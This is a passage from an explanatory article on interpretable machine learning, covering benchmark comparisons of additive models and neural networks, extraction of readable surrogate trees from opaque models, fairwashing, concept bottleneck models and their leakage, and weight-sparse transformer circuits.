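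In a larger comparison, Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that tested additive models against neural networks on 430 data sets, and found that neither was consistently better. The networks tended to do better with more data and more variables. But the data sets were typically small, with a median of 1,400 cases and seven variables, and where the papers reported the number of hidden layers, 70% of the networks had only one. The review therefore provides little evidence about the best current networks.

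In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up a tougher comparison, with 51 data sets hand-picked from 1,053 and a public ranking that they keep up to date. The comparison includes boosted trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. One of those trees is easy to read, but *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) notes that the whole model is hard to interpret because its prediction combines so many of them.

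TabArena rates methods with Elo points, as in chess. A method that leads another by *d* points should beat it on a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of data sets, so a 400-point lead means winning on about ten out of eleven. The ratings in the table below come from a 2026 copy of the TabArena ranking in *TabAbax* (2026), a report on another model for tables. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

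| Method | Type | Elo | Expected wins against EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | pretrained neural network | 1,957 | 98% |
| RealMLP | neural network trained on each table | 1,476 | 78% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,411 | 71% |
| EBM | additive model with pairs | 1,254 | – |
| Random forest | many trees voting | 1,173 | 39% |
| Linear model | one weight per variable | 988 | 18% |

All the methods except Kumo-Tabular had their settings tuned and several versions combined. With default settings, EBM scores about the same as LightGBM, at 1,192 points against 1,184.

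The pretrained networks have changed the dispute most. Developers train them on many other tables, and the networks can then make predictions for a new table without tuning. They now beat boosted trees almost as regularly as they beat additive models. They also lead the 109-entry ranking reported in *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a method can lose on most data sets by margins too small to matter to a bank or a hospital. On the other hand, the EBM in the ranking uses pairs of features, and if Koike is right about those maps, a model that people can actually read may score lower. TabArena also splits its data at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases, whereas a lender's applicants next year may differ from last year's.

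Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their own additive model in both situations. On a benchmark of 300 data sets, it ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. When they removed whole regions from the training data and tested on those regions, it lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 data sets. On average, the share of variation it explained fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's, although two data sets account for more than half of that advantage. The model uses every pair of variables, so with many variables, nobody could look through all its maps.

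These results are consistent with Rudin's claim that readable models are not *necessarily* less accurate, but the stronger claim that they are usually as accurate as opaque ones on tabular data does not fit the 2026 rankings. Average results are a limited guide for a particular lender, which can instead fit an additive model and an opaque one to its own records and compare their errors. That comparison would not show whether its staff would make better decisions with the readable model.

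### Photographs, sound and text

For photographs, sound, video and most work with language, no readable model comes close to the best neural networks. The main obstacle is the inputs. A single pixel means almost nothing, unlike a column headed "age", which means the same thing in every row. The red eye that identifies a western grebe falls on different pixels in every photograph, so a curve for the brightness of one pixel can't represent it. Trees have the same difficulty because each question in an ordinary tree concerns only one variable, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. Adding pairs doesn't solve the problem, because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, which make more than 11 billion pairs.

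A program that sorts film reviews can give each word a weight, positive for "superb" and negative for "dull", and anyone can read the list of weights. But the program gives "not dull, superb" and "not superb, dull" the same total because they contain the same words. To tell them apart, it has to account for how words combine, and there are soon too many combinations for anyone to read.

Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have brought major gains in computer vision, and that "interpretable" is much harder to define there. She maintains that developers can still build some forms of interpretability into such a network without losing accuracy. Parts of its reasoning would then be readable, but the rest of the network would still be layers of numbers.

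## Can an opaque model be copied into a readable one?

If a lender's neural network predicts better than any readable model, the lender can keep the network and fit a surrogate, a readable model that imitates it. The lender runs the network on many inputs, labels each input with the network's output, and fits a decision tree or rule list to the labelled inputs as if the labels were the truth. This works for any model that someone can run, whatever its internal structure.

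Besides using past applicants, the lender can invent new ones and run the network to label them, which takes almost no effort. Extraction methods differ mainly in which inputs they try.

### Extracting a tree

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built a program called TREPAN that works in five steps:

1. Run the network on the training cases and replace their true answers with the network's outputs.
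2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf and so gives every case the same answer.
3. Pick the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − agreement), where reach is the share of cases that end up at that leaf.
4. Collect at least 1,000 cases that reach this leaf, inventing some if necessary, and add the question that best separates the network's different outputs.
5. Go back to step 3, and stop when each leaf almost certainly holds only one kind of output or when the tree reaches a size limit.

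Ordinary tree-building has fewer cases to work with at each successive question, and the invented cases make up for this. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets has 303 heart patients. After four questions that each split the patients evenly, only about 19 are left to help choose the fifth question. With invented cases added, TREPAN can base that question on 1,000 cases. Its questions can also combine conditions, as in "are at least two of these three true: a missed payment, a low income, a new account?"

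Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and tested them on cases that neither the network nor the tree had learned from. The last column of the table below shows the accuracy of C4.5, a standard program that builds trees directly from the data.

| Task | Agreement with network | Questions in tree | Network accuracy | Extracted tree accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
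| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters (where the reading of a gene starts) | 85.7% | 9.2 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 11.2 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's trees on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The combined questions can't fully explain the higher accuracy, because another program that used them without a network reached only 74.6% on heart disease. But the promoter tree gave a different answer from its network in one case in seven, and the networks were tiny by current standards, with one middle layer of at most 40 units. Craven and Shavlik warn that in some domains only a very large tree will match the network closely.

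TREPAN invents a case by drawing each variable separately, so it can produce a 20-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account. The network will output a decision for this impossible person, and the tree may include an unnecessary question just to reproduce that decision. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, first describe the training data as a set of clusters, so that young applicants mostly have new accounts. They then draw new cases directly from the part of the data that a leaf covers. An older method drew cases from everywhere and discarded those that didn't reach the leaf. After ten questions that each halve the cases, only one draw in 1,024 reaches the leaf, so collecting 1,000 cases takes about a million draws.

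Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those of CART, another standard tree-building program, on twelve combinations of task and model. Their trees imitated the model more closely every time. On the one task for which they report a plain agreement rate, a controller that drives a car up a hill, the figures were 81.3% and 78.6%. For yes-or-no tasks they report the F1 score instead:

F1 = 2 × *TP* / (2 × *TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

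*TP* is the number of cases that both the model and the tree mark as positive, *FP* the number that only the tree marks, and *FN* the number that only the model marks. In the earlier loan example, the surrogate reproduced 60 of the network's 100 refusals and refused 10 people whom the network had approved. If refusal counts as positive, the surrogate's F1 is 120 / (120 + 10 + 40), or about 0.71, although it agreed with the network in 95% of cases. Bastani and colleagues' trees had F1 scores from 0.84, for a network that predicts prostate cancer, to 0.997, for one that diagnoses skin diseases.

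### Copying a controller

Some networks control something over time, such as the paddle in the video game Pong. A small mistake by a copy can then lead to a position the network would never have reached. A decision tree fitted only to the network's own games has no example of what to do there.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this in a program called VIPER, which builds on an earlier method, DAGGER. Both methods let the tree play, record the positions it gets into, look up what the network would have done in each one, add these examples to the data and fit a new tree. After several rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree. It also gives more weight to positions where a mistake would be expensive:

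weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*V*(*s*) is the network's expected future reward from position *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its expected reward if it takes action *a* first and then plays as usual. If the ball is far away, the worst move might lower the expected reward from 20 to 19, for a weight of 1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move might lower it from 20 to 0, for a weight of 20.

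The agreement rate does not measure this difference. Bastani and colleagues constructed a small game in which one copy disagrees with the original at only a few steps but gets no reward, because one of those steps is critical. Another copy gets almost the full reward despite disagreeing at a large share of the steps. Anyone choosing between them by agreement rate would pick the worse copy.

VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth the size of DAGGER's, and achieved perfect scores at Pong, at a simplified version of Pong, and at balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their main purpose was to let a computer prove things about the controller, which is far harder with a network. When the researchers checked whether the tree could ever lose the simplified game, they found a starting position from which it did. They fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer.

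A tree that a computer can check may still be too big for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people can't work through the rules behind an action in VIPER's deeper trees by themselves, even though a program can always list them. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

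The Pong tree also has an easier job than a player who looks at the screen, because it is given the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of pixels. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, recent research on readable controllers assumes that a neural network will pick out the objects in the picture, and that network remains opaque.

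### An exact copy

The methods described so far produce approximate copies, but an exact copy is possible for one kind of opaque model, a forest of decision trees that vote. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) turn such a forest into a single tree that gives the same answer for every possible input.

This is possible because each tree in the forest only compares variables with thresholds. Suppose a lender's forest uses three thresholds for income and two for account age. These divide applicants into 4 × 3 = 12 boxes, and all the applicants in a box get the same votes. Running the forest once for each box therefore shows what it would decide for any applicant. The number of boxes grows quickly, though. Ten variables with five thresholds each produce 6¹⁰ boxes, or about 60 million.

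To find the shallowest exact tree, the program considers a region *R* made up of boxes:

depth(*R*) = 0 if the forest gives the same answer everywhere in *R*; otherwise depth(*R*) = the minimum, over all possible cuts, of 1 + max(depth(left part), depth(right part))

The algorithm applies the same rule to each part, remembers the results, and skips cuts that can't improve on the best one so far. Vidal and colleagues prove the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard. In their experiments, the running time grew exponentially with the number of variables.

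Tests of the program used six data sets with 7 to 17 variables each. Every forest had ten trees, each with at most three questions in a row. The table shows the average number of leaves.

| Data | Forest | Shallowest exact tree | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |
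| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| FICO credit data | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| HTRU2 | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |

For the COMPAS data, the Florida records discussed earlier, one exact tree has fewer leaves than the forest it replaces, and the program found it in a tenth of a second. For breast cancer, even the smallest exact tree has 890 leaves, and finding it took 23 minutes. A faster version of the program does not search for the smallest tree but still guarantees an exact match. It took 0.28 seconds on average, and its trees had about 20% more leaves than the smallest ones.

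Pruning starts from the shallowest exact trees and removes every question that has training cases on only one side. This shrinks the breast cancer tree from 2,279 leaves to 36, so almost all of the exact tree covered combinations that no patient in the training data had. Some of these can't occur, such as a pregnant man. Others could occur but are absent from the data, and for a new patient with one of them, the pruned tree may give a different answer from the forest. The pruned tree's average accuracy on test cases was almost the same as the forest's, 80.3% against 80.4%.

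Vidal and colleagues do not expect exact copies of neural networks, which are much less regular than forests. They note that existing methods for networks are still approximate.

### When no small tree exists

Some simple decisions require a large tree. In the parity problem, a model receives *n* yes-or-no inputs and outputs "yes" if an odd number of them are yes. Changing any single input reverses the answer, so a tree that is always right must test every input on every path. It therefore needs 2ⁿ leaves, which is 8 for three inputs, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

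A tree that stops slightly early does no better than chance. If there are ten inputs, with all combinations equally common, a tree with 512 leaves can ask nine questions on every path. At each leaf the remaining input is yes half the time, so the tree agrees with the model only 50% of the time. The usual way of growing a tree fails even sooner, because no first question separates the yes cases from the no cases at all. The method of Bastani, Kim and Bastani stops when no question brings an improvement, so it would return a single leaf.

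The sentence "say yes if the number of yeses is odd" describes the model perfectly, so parity is unreadable only when written as an ordinary tree. If the tree could use questions like "are at least three of the inputs yes?", it would need only *n* + 1 leaves. TREPAN allows such questions but generally can't reuse the same inputs in several of them along one path, so it wouldn't find that tree. A failed extraction can therefore mean either that the model is complicated or that the chosen form doesn't suit it.

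Real models are rarely as hard to copy as parity, but they can cause a milder version of the problem. Yuan and colleagues observe that trees often have to be deep to imitate a complex model, which makes them hard to read. Separate rules are more flexible, but a long, unorganised set is also hard to read. Their program lets users set how long a rule may be, how closely it must match the model and how many cases it must cover.

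Another option is to divide the cases into regions and fit a simple formula in each. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) tested four programs that do this on simulated data. In one test, the programs imitated boosted trees that had learned how the effect of one variable changed smoothly with another. One program's imitations explained 96.3% of the variation in the model's outputs on new data with about two regions, 98.1% with about seven and 99.1% with about fourteen. In another test, four regions were enough to describe the relationship fully. Two of the programs found these regions every time, while the other two split on a different variable and produced a worse imitation with many more regions.

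### Copying the model around one case

A refused applicant doesn't need an account of every decision the lender might make. A local surrogate imitates the model only for cases that resemble hers. The best-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It creates many variants of the applicant, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few variables. For an applicant *x* and an opaque model *f*, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

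*L*(*f*, *g*, *πₓ*) + Ω(*g*)

The first term measures how badly *g* approximates *f* near *x*. It is typically the sum of *πₓ*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all variants *z*, where the weight *πₓ*(*z*) is larger for variants closer to *x*. The second term, Ω(*g*), is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of variables that *g* uses.

A common choice of weight is exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance between the variant and the applicant. A variant at distance *σ* counts 37% as much as the applicant, and one at twice that distance counts 2%. Somebody has to choose *σ* and decide whether a €100 difference in income is larger or smaller than a one-year difference in account age.

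These choices can change the explanation completely. Suppose the applicant earns €1,900 a month, and the network gives people like her a 20% chance of approval up to €2,000 and an 80% chance above it. To keep the sums simple, count all incomes within a given range equally and ignore the rest:

- Within €50 of her income, the network's output never changes, so the surrogate gives income no weight.
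- Within €500, the best straight line rises by about 9 percentage points for every €100.
- Within €1,900, it rises by about 2 percentage points for every €100.

She could not learn from any of these explanations that another €101 a month would raise her chance by 60 points. The middle one at least shows that income matters, but she might conclude from it that €101 would raise her chance by only 9 points. A display of only the weights also leaves out the range they came from.

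Herbinger and colleagues describe choosing the neighbourhood as an unsolved difficulty, and the resulting instability as a major drawback of LIME. Several later versions of LIME try to make its explanations more stable. Local surrogates are also inconvenient for learning how a model behaves in general, because one has to produce and compare many of them.

### How a close copy can mislead

TREPAN's formula for choosing which leaf to improve next can lead it to neglect rare cases. A leaf that 40% of cases reach, with 95% agreement, scores 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. A leaf that 2% of cases reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01. TREPAN improves the common leaf first, and the tree may hit its size limit before TREPAN improves the rare one, where the tree does no better than chance. VIPER addresses the same problem by weighting cases according to how serious a mistake would be, and a lender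 could similarly give extra weight to refusals.

The cases may also change. Bastani, Kim and Bastani studied patient records from two healthcare providers that coded high cholesterol differently. At one, 30% of patients had the code for the "unspecified" form and 2% had the code for the "mixed" form, compared with 18% and 19% at the other. A surrogate that closely matched a model on the first provider's patients could do worse on the second's, because it had seen few patients with the "mixed" code.

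Since the invented cases are random, running the same extraction twice can produce two different trees. Bastani, Kim and Bastani extracted ten trees from one model that predicts diabetes and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of the questions matched with 2,000 invented cases for each question, and 67% matched with 20,000. With the older method that throws away unsuitable cases, only 25% matched.

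Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, prove that under mild assumptions each question in the tree stabilizes as the number of invented cases grows. They assume in their main proofs that one question is better than all the others. When two questions are almost equally good, such as one about monthly income and one about annual income, a small change in the sample can change which one the tree uses. The resulting trees may make nearly the same predictions but give an applicant different reasons. A stable tree can also be unfaithful to the original model, since extraction can produce the same poor imitation every time.

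The size of a surrogate can vary as much as its questions. When Herbinger and colleagues repeated their smooth test 100 times with the same settings and freshly drawn data, one program produced surrogates with 2 to 14 regions. A reader who saw only the smallest surrogate would think the model much simpler than a reader who saw only the largest would.

A company can also exploit the differences between a model and its copy. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed that a readable surrogate can agree closely with an unfair model yet look considerably fairer. They found this in both census data on income and the Florida records. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction.

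A surrogate can agree with a model on most decisions and still not show that the model treats groups differently. Suppose a model approves 350 of 500 men and 300 of 500 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. A surrogate that approves 325 of each has no gap, yet it can agree with the model on 950 of the 1,000 applicants. An auditor who looks only at the surrogate would miss the gap, so the auditor has to measure it in the model's own decisions.

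Aïvodji and colleagues saw a legal loophole here, because the law did not specify what counted as a valid explanation. In 2025 the EU court ruled that people are entitled to know the principles "actually applied", which should make such a surrogate harder to defend.

### Is a copy worth having?

In her paper against explaining opaque models, Rudin argues that a surrogate is either unnecessary or sometimes wrong. If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, the lender could use it to make decisions and wouldn't need the original. If it agrees with the original only 90% of the time, it misdescribes the other 10%, and Rudin argues that people then can't trust the explanation or, by extension, the original model.

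One reply is that making the copy may require the original. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees that C4.5 built from the same data, and Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama found that an existing way of training trees directly failed even at balancing a pole. Someone who extracts a good tree can use it in place of the network, and the tree is then an exact account of the decisions. This is largely consistent with Rudin's view that readable models should make the decisions, but it suggests that training an opaque model first can be a useful way to get one. The evidence is limited, however, because C4.5 picks one question at a time, and a program that searches more thoroughly, as CORELS does for rule lists, might find an equally good tree without a network.

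The dilemma also holds only if a perfect copy would be readable. The 2,279-leaf tree for breast cancer matches its forest exactly, but no doctor would prefer reading it to running the forest. In such a case, people still have to decide how much error to accept in exchange for a readable copy.

The best defence of imperfect copies is that they can suggest where to look. In the diabetes tree, Bastani, Kim and Bastani noticed that among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, counted as low risk. A physician knew of no medical connection but suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. Patients who hadn't seen a doctor might not know they were at risk. The researchers then confirmed the pattern in both the original model and the data. This pattern was dangerous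 because a hospital that relied on the model might withhold preventive care from patients who needed it.

They found another fault in a controller for the pole and cart. In the extracted tree, the choice of action depended on the cart's position, which shouldn't matter. This was probably because the simulation always started from a similar position, so the controller may work poorly from others. In both examples the surrogate's imperfections did little harm, because the researchers used it to form a suspicion that they could test on the original.

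A loan applicant can't run such a test, but the lender can run part of it for her by checking that the surrogate and the network reach the same decision before it sends an explanation. In the earlier example, this check would identify the 40 refused applicants whom the surrogate would have approved, but it can't show that the surrogate's reasons are right for the other 60. The 40 would still need an explanation, which the lender could perhaps provide if it had trained the network from the start to be easy to copy.

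## Can a neural network be trained to be readable?

Ordinary training rewards a network only for its outputs, so it gives no advantage to networks that people can follow. Developers can change this by penalising networks that are hard to imitate, by making the network base its decisions on concepts that people have named, or by removing most of its connections.

### Networks that small trees can imitate

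Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, train a network to minimise

(error on the training cases) + *λ* × (average path length)

The path length is the average number of questions needed to reach an answer in a surrogate tree fitted to the network's outputs. If two thirds of a lender's applicants get a decision after one question and the others after four, the path length is 2. A larger *λ* favours networks that a smaller tree can imitate.

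Training works by calculating how a slight change in each weight would alter the total. This calculation fails for a tree, which stays the same under most slight changes and then gains or loses a question. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and use its smoother estimates to guide the first network's training.

An earlier version of the method penalised the size of a single tree for all cases, and a strong penalty made the network too simple to be accurate. In the regional version, experts first divide the cases into groups that make sense to them, such as grouping intensive-care patients by severity of illness, and each group gets its own tree. Penalising the total path length across all groups could make the trees for easy groups trivial and leave those for hard groups complicated, so the penalty applies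 only to the groups with the longest paths.

In a test on artificial data with five regions, a network trained without any penalty was 83.0% accurate, and its trees used 17.9 questions on average. The single-tree penalty raised accuracy to 84.5% and cut the average to 6.3 questions, while the regional penalty raised accuracy to 93.1% with an average of 8.2. The test conditions were favourable to the penalties. The true pattern did change from region to region, and the training data were few and noisy, so any sensible push towards simplicity was likely to help.

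On six real data sets, the trees gave the same answer as the network in 88% to 91% of cases, averaging 89%. Wu and colleagues want the network to differ from the trees in a small share of difficult cases, where it can use patterns too complicated for a small tree. At 100% agreement, the network would have learned exactly the same decisions as the trees. Raising *λ* brings agreement close to 100% but lowers accuracy.

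Like any surrogate, the trees do not make the decisions they are used to explain. If the design works as intended, they fail on the difficult cases, where people may most want an explanation. Such training might reduce the lender's 40 unexplained refusals, but it is not meant to eliminate them.

Two doctors who looked at the trees found them useful. One, an intensive-care specialist, confirmed that a patient's mental status was a key factor in the use of ventilators. The other, who treated HIV, preferred a network's tree to one built directly from the data because its questions captured more about the genetics of the virus. Their comments show that the trees are plausible, but they don't establish that the trees are faithful to the networks. The method also slows training. In the intensive-care experiment, one ordinary pass through the data took 2.4 seconds, while updating the path-length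 estimates for five regions took about 46 seconds. Developers need not update the estimates after every pass.

### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model puts the readable part on the way to the decision. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build it in two stages:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), then *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

The first stage, *g*, is a neural network that turns an input *x* into scores *ĉ* for concepts that people have chosen. The second stage, *f*, computes the output *ŷ* from these scores alone. In one task, the model grades arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Radiologists have to rate these concepts for every training X-ray, but not for new ones.

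In a simplified example, the second stage calculates the grade by adding half the score for narrowing to three quarters of the score for bone spurs. For one patient, the first stage gives narrowing a 1 and bone spurs a 2, so the grade is 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 2, on a scale from 0 to 3. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0, the second stage lowers the grade to 0.5. The calculation also supports the statement "without the bone spur, the grade would have been 0.5". This describes how the model grades the knee, not necessarily how removing a real spur would affect the disease. As Koh and colleagues point out, a model could use swelling as a sign of arthritis even if removing the swelling would leave the arthritis unchanged.

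Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the radiologists' recorded ratings. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model in this test, and the researchers say more careful studies with people would be needed to show that a doctor and the model together do better than either alone.

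The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy for knees. The best versions had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The bottleneck model was less accurate than an ordinary network on photographs of 200 bird species, where it used 112 concepts such as wing colour. The ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time, while the bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time when both stages were trained together and about 24% when they were trained separately.

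The bird model did better than the ordinary network when the background changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's error rose to 63%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share the same wing colours and beak shapes, so these features appeared on many backgrounds, which made the background less useful for predicting them.

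Naming the concepts doesn't make the second stage readable. In the knee model, that stage was a small three-layer neural network. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that developers either leave the second stage opaque or simplify it and lose accuracy. They copy it into small trees instead, which are again surrogates. Koh and colleagues tried replacing the knee model's network with a plain weighted sum. It was about as accurate as the network at first but improved less when they corrected the concepts, and they could not explain why.

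### What else a concept score can carry

The second stage of a bottleneck model receives only the scores, so the decision must depend on them. But a score labeled "bone spur" may also contain information unrelated to bone spurs. Researchers call this leakage.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They had removed all fours and fives from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", and a model that relied on those correct values alone would be right 50% of the time. Their model was right 69% of the time, so the values it gave the two concepts must have carried other information about the digit.

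This happens because the first stage outputs a probability rather than a plain "no". One digit might get 0.03 for "is a four" and another 0.001, because the first looks slightly more like a four. Those small differences carry information about the digit's shape, and the second stage learned to use it. Similarly, a lender's model could give two applicants 0.71 and 0.74 for "stable income" when their incomes are equally stable, and the difference could reflect their postcodes. An applicant told that her income was the problem would see the score the model used, but not that it also reflected her postcode.

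Leakage can be almost complete when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent statements were true, but the model had named scores for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured the chance that the model would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A network given the true values of the two statements reached 0.875, the maximum possible from those values alone. The bottleneck model reached 0.999, so information about the third statement must have passed through the scores named after the other two.

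Several obvious remedies failed:

- Training the first stage without reference to the final task doesn't prevent leakage, since the digit model had learned in this way.
- An extra score without a name, meant to absorb whatever the named concepts miss, did not reliably pick up the missing statement. It sometimes contained information about the named ones instead.
- A method that makes the scores uncorrelated still left each concept predictable from the parts of the network assigned to the others.

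Rounding every score to yes or no works better. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that on data whose concepts are unrelated to the answer, rounding reduced a suspiciously high accuracy to the expected level of about 50%. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as when a spur is only faintly visible. The researchers recovered some of this information by combining rounded scores with estimates of the first stage's uncertainty, without bringing back the leakage. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry more information about the input than expected. Twenty such scores have more than a million possible combinations, so a long list of concepts can still leak a lot of information.

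Replacing a model's concept scores with the true ratings can reveal leakage. When Koh and colleagues did this with a knee model trained with very little emphasis on concept accuracy, its grades became slightly worse. The second stage evidently relied on information in the scores other than the concepts they were named for. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), leakage also appears in the distribution of the scores, which has patterns that the concept alone would not produce.

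### Concepts in language models

Ten concepts may be enough to describe a knee, but no short list covers everything a language model writes about. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun building concepts into the core structure of language models.

One alternative is to use sentences as the bottleneck. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), one stage describes a picture in words, and another chooses a category from the caption alone. The decision therefore depends on the caption, unlike in the work of Hendricks and colleagues, where the bird captions came after the decision. In one test of the caption model, the researchers used pictures from the 20 categories it got wrong most often and added one typical characteristic of the correct category to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers,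 which shows that the words influence the decision. But because the added words came from the correct category, the test resembles giving the model a hint, and it doesn't show that the original captions described the pictures correctly.

*Chat-CBM* (2025) gives the named concepts to an existing language model, which makes the decision. People can then correct the concepts, add new ones or give advice in ordinary language. The drawback is that the second stage is now an opaque model, far larger than the one Koh and colleagues used for knees. In the bird model, this stage was a weighted sum.

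The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. The team collected more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with them. Just before the output, the model calculates each candidate token's score as a sum, so readers can see exactly how much each named concept contributed. Part of the sum comes from unnamed components, which represent information missing from the list of concepts.

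The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues also report that the penalty for using concepts does not grow with model size, and that larger models predict the concepts more accurately and rely on them more. If others confirm this, it would undercut the common view that the penalty for readability grows as models improve.

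An exact sum still doesn't guarantee that each concept's score contains only information about that concept. Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments were far smaller, but their results are a reason to test for leakage here too. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that uses adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from the unnamed component. This stops the unnamed component from duplicating the named ones, but it doesn't prevent other information from leaking into the named scores.

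### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) train transformers, the usual type of network for language models, with most of the weights set to zero. They don't choose any concepts in advance. In an ordinary network, each unit has so many connections that a concept can be spread over many units, and each unit can take part in many concepts. Both are harder when each unit has only a few connections.

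After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every layer and sets the others to zero. It starts with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models.

The models learned to continue Python programs. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations each, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task when all the other units were fixed at their average activation. They call these units and their connections a circuit.

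The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one unit is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel is active at every opening bracket, and the network averages it over all the preceding tokens. If the average is high enough, the network treats the list as nested and closes it with two brackets. But the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but 0.02 in 100, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The network should therefore mistake a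 long nested list for a simple one. Gao and colleagues tested the complete network on long lists, and it did make this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability.

That is good evidence that the averaging determines the model's output, because the researchers used the diagram to predict an error they would otherwise have had little reason to look for. More generally, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance, and disabling a circuit's few units severely harmed performance on the task. But the detailed accounts cover only three tasks, which the researchers chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

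Gao and colleagues concede that fixing units at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A few units may be able to do a task when all the others are fixed, even if the complete network normally does it another way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main results on English sentences, with tasks such as choosing the pronoun that fits a name. He argues that searching for small circuits produces unfaithful ones. His objection seems less serious for the bracket circuit, because the predicted mistake appeared in the complete network.

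In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid that search by examining one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change, and have a language model describe what those places have in common. They then test the description on new text by restoring the weight only where the description applies. The description passes if this undoes at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight only in the other places undoes at most 25%.

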